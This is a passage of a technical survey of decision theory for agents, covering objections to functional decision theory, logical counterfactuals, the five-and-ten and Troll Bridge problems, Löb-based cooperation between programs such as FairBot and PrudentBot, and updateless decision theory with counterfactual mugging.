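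FDT recommends the left-hand box. If the algorithm's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in it, and the agent would have saved $100. Taking the bomb violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. He thinks that any plausible theory must respect this principle.

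FDT gives this advice only if burning to death is less bad than losing $100 a trillion trillion times over, or $10²⁶ in total. An agent that would pay any price to avoid burning would also take the right box under FDT. But MacAskill could make the same objection with something milder than a bomb.

The researcher Abram Demski replies that MacAskill is judging a bet after seeing the result. An agent disposed to go left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and complaining about that one is like a gambler complaining that a good bet lost. Someone who helped edit a later FDT paper compares it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that went on to crash. These comparisons leave out that MacAskill's agent sees the bomb before it chooses, whereas the gambler and the passengers can't undo their choices once they know the outcome.

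A better reply, from several commenters, is that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows exactly what each option will bring, and keeping the money is better. MacAskill accepts this. He would assess acts and dispositions separately, so that it is rational to be someone who pays but irrational to pay. Anyone who thinks the act of paying is rational has to give up the principle and needs another reason for not taking the bomb.

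Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it went left. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows the predictor made a mistake, and it can safely go right because she never predicted its response to a bomb. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would still go right, since a simulation has nothing to lose, but an agent that wants the real person to do well has reason to go left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stating that the prediction was about someone who sees a bomb.

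### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill's other main objection, which concerns the arrows in the diagram, is that nothing physical settles which algorithm a machine is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign has its usual meaning, but does ordinary arithmetic if people in that country use the sign the other way round. Whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation, and so would FDT's advice. With enough freedom of interpretation, part of the US economy might also count as running the algorithm.

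One commenter answers that the two machines need only be equivalent under some translation, so it doesn't matter if the agent outputs "two boxes" and the simulation outputs "deux boîtes". This works for the calculators, where one simple rule translates every answer. It helps less with the economy, because somebody would have to say which translations are too contrived to count. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the first peer-reviewed presentation of FDT, concede that a full version needs an account of similarity between algorithms and, separately, an account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give.

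Many predictors don't run or examine the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor knows only where people come from. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Several defenders of FDT think this is correct, because taking both boxes doesn't change where someone comes from. Neal reaches the same verdict about his own predictor, which sorts people into categories. But one-boxers are richer on average here too, so an FDT agent can't justify one-boxing elsewhere just by pointing to one-boxers' winnings, and must add that the prediction depends on its algorithm.

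This leads MacAskill to object that FDT's recommendation can change abruptly. If a mindless process, like the gene in the gum example, gradually becomes more like a person making predictions, at some stage a tiny change must switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Defenders reply that every theory has switching points, as when a hotel's price rises until a traveller prefers the one next door. But the traveller is nearly indifferent when she switches, whereas FDT's valuation could jump from favouring two boxes by $1,000 to favouring one by hundreds of thousands. The jump disappears if the agent assigns a probability to the claim that the process depends on its algorithm, and lets that probability rise gradually. The agent would still need to know what it means for a process to depend on its algorithm.

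### A thousand numbered volunteers

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to groups. Ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. CDT agents stay home unless they already expect the others to vote. FDT agents vote if they know that they all reason alike, and each gains $999,000.

Agents that reason alike have more trouble when the best result requires them to act differently. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate or randomize. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, while volunteers get nothing. Since the agents all do the same thing, either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets nothing, so no one should volunteer.

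If each agent is given a number from 1 to 1,000 and can see it, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. FDT's advice depends on the version. With the 2017 formula, agents with different numbers have different inputs and therefore different nodes. loops thinks that each would treat the others' choices as independent of its own and not volunteer. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that first chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and then takes the action that the policy assigns to what the agent has seen.

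Under the best policies, only the agent with one particular number volunteers. Before learning its number, an agent can expect about $999,000 from such a policy. If the agents could randomize but didn't use the numbers, they would do best by each volunteering with a probability of about 0.7%, which would average about $992,000.

There are 1,000 of these best policies, one for each possible volunteer, and the formula gives no way to choose among them. Identical agents will break the tie in the same way, so they will all settle on the same volunteer. Agents that follow FDT but break ties differently may end up with several volunteers or none. If each picked one of the 1,000 policies independently and at random, there would be a 37% chance that nobody volunteered. Programs from two different companies could therefore both follow FDT and still fail to coordinate.

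Learning its number can also remove a CDT agent's reason to switch to FDT. Suppose the shared tie-breaking rule picks number 1. A CDT agent that doesn't yet know its number would want all 1,000 agents, itself included, to switch to FDT. Once it learns that it is number 1, it would rather not switch, because switching would only commit it to paying the dollar. An agent that already follows FDT pays the dollar even though it knows it is number 1, because it is still following the policy that looked best before any agent had a number.

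## Reasoning about what one's own program would do

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates each option by supposing that its algorithm outputs that option. But a deterministic program has only one output for any given input. If the program will output "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" means supposing something mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. A **logical counterfactual** is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output other than its actual one.

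Ordinary logic can't evaluate these statements because anything follows from a contradiction. If a program outputs 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and its output in Newcomb's problem is 1, then supposing that it outputs 2 implies that 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box holds a million dollars. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal blog, quotes Wolfgang Schwarz's version of this objection, in which the box would be empty, contain a million and also contain a round square. FDT therefore needs what Levinstein and Soares call nontrivial logical counterfactuals, where some conclusions follow from the false supposition and others don't.

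It is also unclear what should follow from supposing that a mathematical truth is false. The blog essay points out that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, addition might have a single exception for those two numbers, the plus sign might mean subtraction, or "1048" might stand for some other number. Similarly, if FDT recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem, it might be the same theory with one exception or a different theory. A predictor who had watched the agent play other games would have seen different behavior in the two cases.

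### Taking $5 instead of $10

A designer might try to avoid false suppositions by making the agent rely only on statements it can prove, such as "if I take this option, I get $10". In formal logic, "if P, then Q" rules out only the case where P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can mislead an agent that reasons about its own code.

The agent can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own source code and exactly how its surroundings work, and it follows this rule:

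- Search every proof up to some enormous length for a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*".
- If any proved statement of this form has *x* greater than *y*, take the $5. Otherwise take the $10.

Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The agent can reason about *S* as follows.

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof within the length limit.
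2. The agent will find the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. It won't take the $10, so the second half of *S* is automatically true.
5. Therefore, if *S* has a proof, *S* is true.

So far the agent has shown only that *S* would be true if it had a proof. The missing step comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let □φ mean that the statement φ has a proof in the system, and let ⊢ mean "the system proves". **Löb's theorem** is then

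if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then it can prove φ itself. (The theorem also makes it hard for an AI to trust a successor that reasons as it does.)

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ has one. Combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ, and by assumption a proof of φ makes φ true. The system has now shown that if ψ has a proof, then φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ. It can check this proof too, and φ follows.

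By step 5, a proof of *S* would make *S* true, so by Löb's theorem the system proves *S*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has not proved anything false, because it doesn't take the $10. It can also prove that it would get $10 if it took the $10, but this doesn't change its choice, because its rule is to act on any proof that favours the $5.

The length limit complicates the argument, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. If the limit is too low for the agent to find the proof of *S*, it takes the $10, so this agent does worse when it can search further.

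Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) describes the general danger as self-fulfilling certainty. An agent that becomes sure which action it will take can prove that any other action would be terrible, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. It then takes the action it was sure of. In this simple case, the agent might avoid the problem by acting on the first pair of values it proves, since the proof that $10 is worth $10 is very short. But its choice would then depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

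A more principled fix, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose it could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. Since it can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, it could then prove that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would make it take the $10, so its proof system would have proved something false. The misleading proof therefore can't exist if the system proves only truths.

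This rule fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gains $10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying put. If it crosses while its formal system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses $10. The system is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe. But if the agent had a proof that crossing loses $10, it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing pays, or if it had proved that it wouldn't cross and the chicken rule then made it cross. Either way the system would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing loses $10 would therefore make that claim true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing loses $10, and it never crosses. In the discussion below her essay, Taylor accepts that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that use the chicken rule.

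### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before playing Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a comment to one copy would make both defect. It could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent did the same, neither simulation would finish.

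Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does.

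1. By the definition of FairBot, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and get 2 points. The result depends on which action requires a proof. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other defected, and otherwise cooperated, both would defect by the same argument.

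The proof uses only what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and sometimes even if they use different formal systems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains in a later account of the proof that a player cannot gain by submitting another program against FairBot. A program that defects gets only 1 point, because FairBot defects too, and a program that cooperates gets at most 2.

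FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 points, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

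PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a statement has no proof would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't do. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

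The second test replaces the question "what would my opponent do if I defected?" with "what does my opponent do against DefectBot?", which has an ordinary mathematical answer. But the two questions can have different answers. A program that defects only against DefectBot would pass both tests, so PrudentBot would cooperate with it and miss the extra point it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind.

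*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 3 December 2026) describes a variant of FairBot that searches for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. The original FairBot would cooperate with everyone if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, because it could then prove anything. The new version acts on whichever of two statements it proves first. It cooperates if it proves that a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. It defects if it proves that a proof of its opponent's defection comes earlier in the search than a proof of its own defection. If it proves neither, it runs forever.

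transhumanist_atom_understander found these conditions by brute force and offers no deeper rationale for them. The new program defects against DefectBot and cooperates with both CooperateBot and itself. The software that checked the first two results ran out of time on the third, but Anthropic's AI model Claude found an intermediate result from which Löb's theorem completes the proof.

### Worlds where the mathematics is different

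FairBot's rule fits one game, but an FDT agent has to compare its options in any problem it meets. Kocurek (2024) argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this comparison doesn't always require the agent to suppose something impossible. "My decision algorithm" can mean a particular mathematical function, whose outputs could not have been different, or it can mean "whichever algorithm I use", and the agent could have used another one. People rarely know exactly how they decide, so the second reading usually suits them. But an AI that has read its own source code, and is certain that it would be running that code whatever the code's output, still has to suppose something impossible.

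Such an agent could reason about impossible worlds. Philosophers often evaluate "if it had rained, the match would have stopped" by considering the rainy worlds most similar to the actual one. The same method can include worlds where a program gives an output it can't give. These worlds don't have to obey ordinary logic, so one falsehood can be true there without making every other falsehood true. A related approach adds nodes for mathematical facts to causal diagrams, as FDT does.

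Schwarz worried that probabilities would break down in such worlds, because if a statement and its negation are both certain, their probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Kocurek replies that "not" can mean something different in the agent's reasoning than in a theorist's description of it. The agent's "not" may not follow the usual rules, but the theorist's probabilities still add up to 1.

Kocurek prefers to avoid impossible worlds. On his account, a person who supposes that 2 + 2 = 5 is considering another interpretation of the symbols that makes the sentence true. This explains how someone could reason about the supposition, but it leaves a vast number of interpretations to choose from. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reinterprets only its own program's output will favour taking both boxes, while one that also reinterprets the output of the predictor's copy will favour taking only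 one. Kocurek accepts that his account is incomplete and suggests that AI systems might learn which assumptions work best for particular kinds of problem. That could be useful, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as working well, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about that.

### Forgetting what one will do

An agent could instead erase some of its knowledge until more than one choice becomes possible. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a 2019 essay, applies this to the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows it maximizes its winnings can deduce that it will take the $10, so only one choice is consistent with what it knows. It should therefore forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average payoff is then

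5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*,

which is highest when *p* = 0. The agent takes the $10, and since it supposed nothing impossible, the misleading proof never arises.

People already plan in this way. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), a parable by transhumanist_atom_understander, describes robots that launch pizzas across an asteroid belt. Their usual simulation covers only the pizza's flight, and shows that one route takes 15 minutes and another an hour. A more detailed simulation also includes the robot and its code, so it can show only the launch the robot will actually make. A robot that tries to plan with it sees a simulated robot starting its own simulation, and so on until the memory runs out. The robots go back to the less realistic version because it lets them compare routes.

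Erasing too much also causes trouble. Suppose the predictor is perfect in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. After one-boxing, the agent gets to choose between another $1,000 and another $2,000, while after two-boxing it gets to choose between nothing and $10 million. If it has erased its knowledge that it prefers more money, it can't predict its second choice, so it can't tell what the first is worth. The 2019 essay recommends comparing complete plans instead. The best plan that starts with one box yields $1,002,000, and the best that starts with two yields $10,001,000.

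The agent still needs a rule for what to erase. With a perfect predictor and no later choices, a two-boxer could never see the million, so the agent has to forget what it sees before it can consider both options. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a two-boxer could see the million, so nothing forces the agent to forget it. If the agent remembers it, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. It would be odd for such a small change in accuracy to reverse the recommendation.

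### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

A program that hasn't finished calculating its output can treat that output as uncertain. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Prices change as a program proves more statements. By their standard, the prices are good enough if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

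For example, the price of "the quadrillionth digit of π is a 7" should be around 10 cents if nobody has a quick way to do better than guessing. Once a program has calculated the digit, the price goes to $1 or $0. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets their standard, though it is far too slow for practical use.

An agent could use such probabilities to estimate how much it will win given that its program outputs "take the $10". The estimate is consistent as long as the agent gives that output some probability. But it conditions on the output, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), and doesn't always lead to the choice FDT recommends. The estimate is also unreliable for options the agent is almost sure it won't take, since the agent has little experience of them. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally choosing at random, which sacrifices some expected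 winnings each time and may be dangerous when a single mistake could do great harm.

A commenter on Taylor's 2020 essay suggests that an agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as ratios of other probabilities. The agent could then have an estimate for an option even if it was certain that it wouldn't take that option. The commenter says such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

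### Do the counterfactuals exist?

Taylor went further in October 2026 in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, posted under the name jessicata. She argues that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so nobody can turn FDT into an adequate formal theory. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on a cat but have no way to do it. She limits her argument to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 formula, excluding timeless and updateless decision theory and versions of EDT that use logical uncertainty.

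If a program halts and outputs 1, a mathematical theory strong enough to reason about programs can prove this by following the program step by step. Adding the claim that the program outputs 2 therefore makes the theory inconsistent. Functional decision theory's formula avoids this contradiction only if someone supplies a diagram showing what else changes with the output. Researchers can discover causal diagrams by experiment, for instance by changing a drug's dose and watching what happens, but they cannot discover this diagram that way because no experiment can change the output of a fixed mathematical function.

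Yudkowsky and Soares had already called finding these diagrams perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but they described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Taylor thinks it is both, and that the question of which diagram is correct is not well posed.

Defenders of FDT can reply that its rivals have a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory (CDT) treats the agent's act as a single node in a diagram, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors. If some choices require so much calculation that the machine overheats, a diagram without transistors may omit the overheating. EDT also leaves an act's value undefined once the agent has deduced that it won't perform the act.

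This reply shows that Taylor's argument alone is not a reason to prefer CDT or EDT, but it does not make FDT well defined. CDT also seems easier to define. Someone using CDT can suppose that a transistor misfires, which may contradict the laws of physics but does not contradict mathematics. With FDT, they have to suppose that the function itself has a different output, so that the predictor's copy changes too.

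Other responses try to use less theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online post, sets logical counterfactuals aside and does not try to define when two algorithms are the same. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes that an agent should rule out suppositions that lead to contradictions, leaving only the act that FDT really recommends. The essay presents this proposal as speculative, and the proposal has a serious flaw. For the agent that takes the $5, supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, so this test would approve the worse choice.

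In 2020, Taylor proposed instead that an agent that acted differently would have had different source code. Suppose a robot reads its code, *A*, and turns left. If it had turned right, its code would have been different, say *B*, and it would have read *B*. This supposition is consistent, and it resembles Kocurek's reading of "my decision algorithm" as "whichever algorithm I use". It also blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem, because a proof that code *A* takes the $5 doesn't show what would follow if the agent had other code.

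The same commenter objected that worlds where the agent has different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose that turning left has always paid $10 and turning right would pay $5. To consider turning right, the agent has to imagine a world that produced a program that turns right despite that experience. In a few such worlds, turning right might earn an enormous reward. The agent might then turn right because its counterparts in those worlds would, even though this wouldn't bring about the reward.

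Taylor answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a program built to choose the better option picks the worse one. But she agreed that the imagined worlds could be odd in a way that causes problems, and compared this to the smoking lesion case. She expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an agent's choice as evidence about what sort of agent it is.

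## Updateless decision theory: choosing a plan before observing

Even an agent with a perfect account of logical counterfactuals would have to choose which probabilities to use with them. It could use its current probabilities or its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the prior. A UDT agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance, had it considered that it might end up in its present situation.

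### A bet the agent has already lost

The usual test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version with smaller sums. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, knows that the predictor is honest, and will never play again.

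| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to end up $45 better off than one that refuses. But once the agent learns that the coin landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing, now or later. Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, who got home alive, this agent would be paying for a prize it knows it has missed.

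An agent that updates on the coin will therefore want to bind itself beforehand, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit a larger sum if it refuses. The latest point at which it would sign depends on its decision theory. Suppose the predictor scans a program on Sunday, tosses the coin on Monday and announces the result on Tuesday. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that a program using causal decision theory (CDT) will commit only before the scan, because a later commitment can't cause the prediction. A program using evidential decision theory (EDT) will still commit on Monday, because it treats its commitment as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. On Tuesday, after hearing "heads", both refuse.

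(As in Neal's argument about near-perfect predictors, either might still pay if it thought it could be a simulation inside the predictor's calculation.)

### One response at a time, or the whole policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), while Yudkowsky's timeless theory was still unpublished. He treats the agent as a program, *S*, whose input contains all its memories and sensory data, and the world as a larger program that runs *S* inside it. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the world program would run if *S* gave that output. In the mugging, the world program uses *S*'s response to "heads" both on heads, when the predictor asks for money, and on tails, when the predictor works out what *S* would have done. The agent never sets the probability of tails to zero, and it ignores only the possibilities that its response can't affect.

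Let *u* be utility and let π\* be the agent's own policy, so that π\*(*o*) = *a* means "I respond to observation *o* with action *a*". An EDT agent that has observed *o* chooses

argmaxₐ E(*u* | *o*, π\*(*o*) = *a*).

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, leaves out the observation:

π\*(*o*) = argmaxₐ E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*).

The agent now averages over its whole prior. Its observations determine which response it is choosing, but no longer change how much weight it gives each possible world. When it sees heads, it compares an average of $45 for paying with $0 for refusing, so it pays.

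Dai's formula conditions on the response, as EDT does, instead of setting a node in a diagram, as functional decision theory does. It still needs probabilities for what programs will output, and Dai left those to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

In 2010 he found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself because it chooses each response separately. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

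Let *q* be its probability that the other press is red. The values are then

red: 5*q*

green: 10(1 − *q*).

Red is better when *q* is above ⅔. At *q* = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. An agent with that expectation in both rounds presses red twice and gets $5, and its expectation is correct. This problem arises only because the experimenter tells the agent which round it is in. If the rounds looked identical, the agent would have to choose a single response for both, and it would choose green.

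Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies:

π\* = argmax over π of E(*u* | π\* = π).

The button game has four policies. Pressing green in both rounds yields $10, pressing red in both yields $5, and the two policies that mix colors yield nothing, so the agent presses green twice, regardless of what it would otherwise have expected itself to do.

However, the number of policies grows very fast. Two actions and 20 possible observations already give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles every response in one huge calculation, because a realistic agent has to do some thinking when it meets a situation. So when they ask whether an updateless agent would modify itself, they also study UDT 1.0, assuming that coordination failures don't arise.

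### Using evidence without updating

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, since a policy may assign different actions to different observations. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. What it says after a red first ball matters only in worlds where the first ball is red. Four of the nine remaining balls are then red, so a stated probability of *x* earns an average score of

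(4/9) log *x* + (5/9) log(1 − *x*),

which is highest at *x* = 4/9. Ordinary updating gives the same number.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of the mugging to show when the two approaches differ. The predictor's coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts.

In Version A, if the final toss is tails, the predictor works out what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. Let *h* be the probability of heads given the practice tosses. A policy of paying after them is worth

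100(1 − *h*) − 10*h* = 100 − 110*h*,

so the agent pays if *h* is below 10/11. After *n* heads in *n* practice tosses, *h* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine heads in a row bring it to exactly 10/11, and after ten the agent refuses. It has learned from the practice tosses as anybody would, though it still doesn't update on the final one.

In Version B, the predictor instead gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. If a run of practice tosses had probability *w* in advance, paying after it adds *w* to the agent's chance of a prize when the final toss is tails. Tails has a probability of one half in advance, so paying after that run gains an expected $50*w* and costs an expected $10*hw*. Since *h* is at most 1, the gain exceeds the cost, and the agent should pay whatever it has seen, even a thousand heads in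 a row.

More generally, the agent acts as if it had updated when its choice in one situation has almost no effect on how likely the other situations are or on how well it does in them. This is true of most everyday decisions, so an updateless agent would usually behave like one that updates.

### Should the agent pay?

The argument against paying is that the coin has already landed, the agent knows the result, and handing over $10 improves nothing in the actual world. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that most people will agree to pay if the predictor is a regular part of life and often makes such offers. But people who pay would then get richer over time, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether to pay when the request will never be repeated.

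A commenter under Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. A man is out when the company's van comes, so his friend Bob buys a ticket for him, picks the losing one, and asks the man to repay the $100. Another commenter agrees that the man owes it. Others reply that he has a friendship to protect and would like Bob to do similar favours again, neither of which applies to the predictor.

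Another commenter defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed tails and the predictor had said, "I would have given you the prize, but you would have refused to pay." The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays, and it can't be that sort unless it pays when asked. The reply that Joyce's Rachel gave about Newcomb's problem also applies here, since one can wish for a disposition without thinking the act it leads to is rational.

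Defenders of updating can add that the agent should have bound itself in advance, and that its decision rule isn't to blame if it had no chance to. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used this defence of standard decision theory for cases where agents who can't bind themselves choose a disastrous series of actions. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected. The defence is also of little use to someone designing an AI, because the AI may face situations that nobody thought to bind it against.

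A symmetrical variant removes luck from the problem. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $10 and gives the agent $100 if it would also have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both results always gains $90, and one that refuses on both always gets nothing. But an agent that updates may still pay if it takes its answer as evidence of what it would have done on the other result. The variant is therefore a better argument against CDT than against updating.

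The remaining disagreement is arguably about values. UDT's utility function covers all the possible worlds in the prior, so the agent still cares about the tails world after learning that it isn't in it. Someone who cares only about what happens to her in the world she is in has no reason to pay. Philosophers call such values indexical. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists them among the theory's unsolved problems. They aren't reflectively consistent, and UDT assumes that the agent has none, but people seem to have them. By then he was unsure whether UDT was on the right track.

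A designer who writes the code before the toss has an easier choice, because at that point a program that pays is worth $45 more to her than one that refuses. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post suggests building the designer's perspective into the AI by having it answer each input as its creator would have if she had filled in a giant table of responses.

### A prior that evidence can't correct

A bad prior does little harm in problems like the urn, where the agent's policy can follow the evidence, but it can do a lot of harm in Version B of the biased-coin mugging. There, the agent pays after a thousand heads because its prior treats every bias as equally likely. If nearly all such coins favour heads, that prior is wrong, and the agent will still act on it no matter how many practice tosses it sees.

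The prior also has to cover predictors the agent never meets. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse to pay in the mugging. Suppose No-mega's reward is $100, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and the original predictor otherwise. Paying is then worth 45(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 100*p*, so the agent should refuse if *p* is above 9/29, or about 31%. It should refuse even when it meets the original predictor, because its response to that predictor also determines what it would get from No-mega.

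One answer is that No-mega is no more likely than an opposite being who rewards paying, so the two roughly cancel out. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about the prior that UDT does not require an agent to share. In the discussion of his 2023 post, Dai says of a related theory that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. A commenter replies that it clearly is subjective, because no prior is best in every possible universe.

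### Ignoring what one has worked out

An AI learns by calculating as well as by observing. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $10. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before doing the calculation, the agent gives each result a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value $45 higher than refusing. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

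If the agent sticks to its earlier beliefs, it pays for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. If the predictor came back every week with the same digit, the agent would lose $10 each week for as long as it kept its policy. If it instead updated on all its calculations, it would refuse to pay, even though before calculating the digit it would want to bind itself to pay. It could also avoid calculating the digit, but it might need the answer for something else.

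*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* distinguishes between honoring commitments an agent never made and deferring to its early beliefs about mathematics. An agent can't think through every useful commitment when it starts running, so it makes sense for it to act later as though it had made them. Deferring to what it believed about mathematics at the start goes further and is harder to defend. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible". In logical induction, the method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, early probabilities can be almost anything because the program has had no time to make them coherent.

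They would like an agent to treat calculations as it treats the practice tosses in Version A, acting as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. Nobody yet knows how to specify this. A policy needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent is only thinking. They propose using the agent's entire state of belief. But a statement listing all of an agent's current probabilities is far longer than any statement it has assigned a probability so far, so the agent can't yet assign a probability to each state of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification of logical induction that deals with the length problem, but other parts of the theory remain conjecture.

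### Racing to commit

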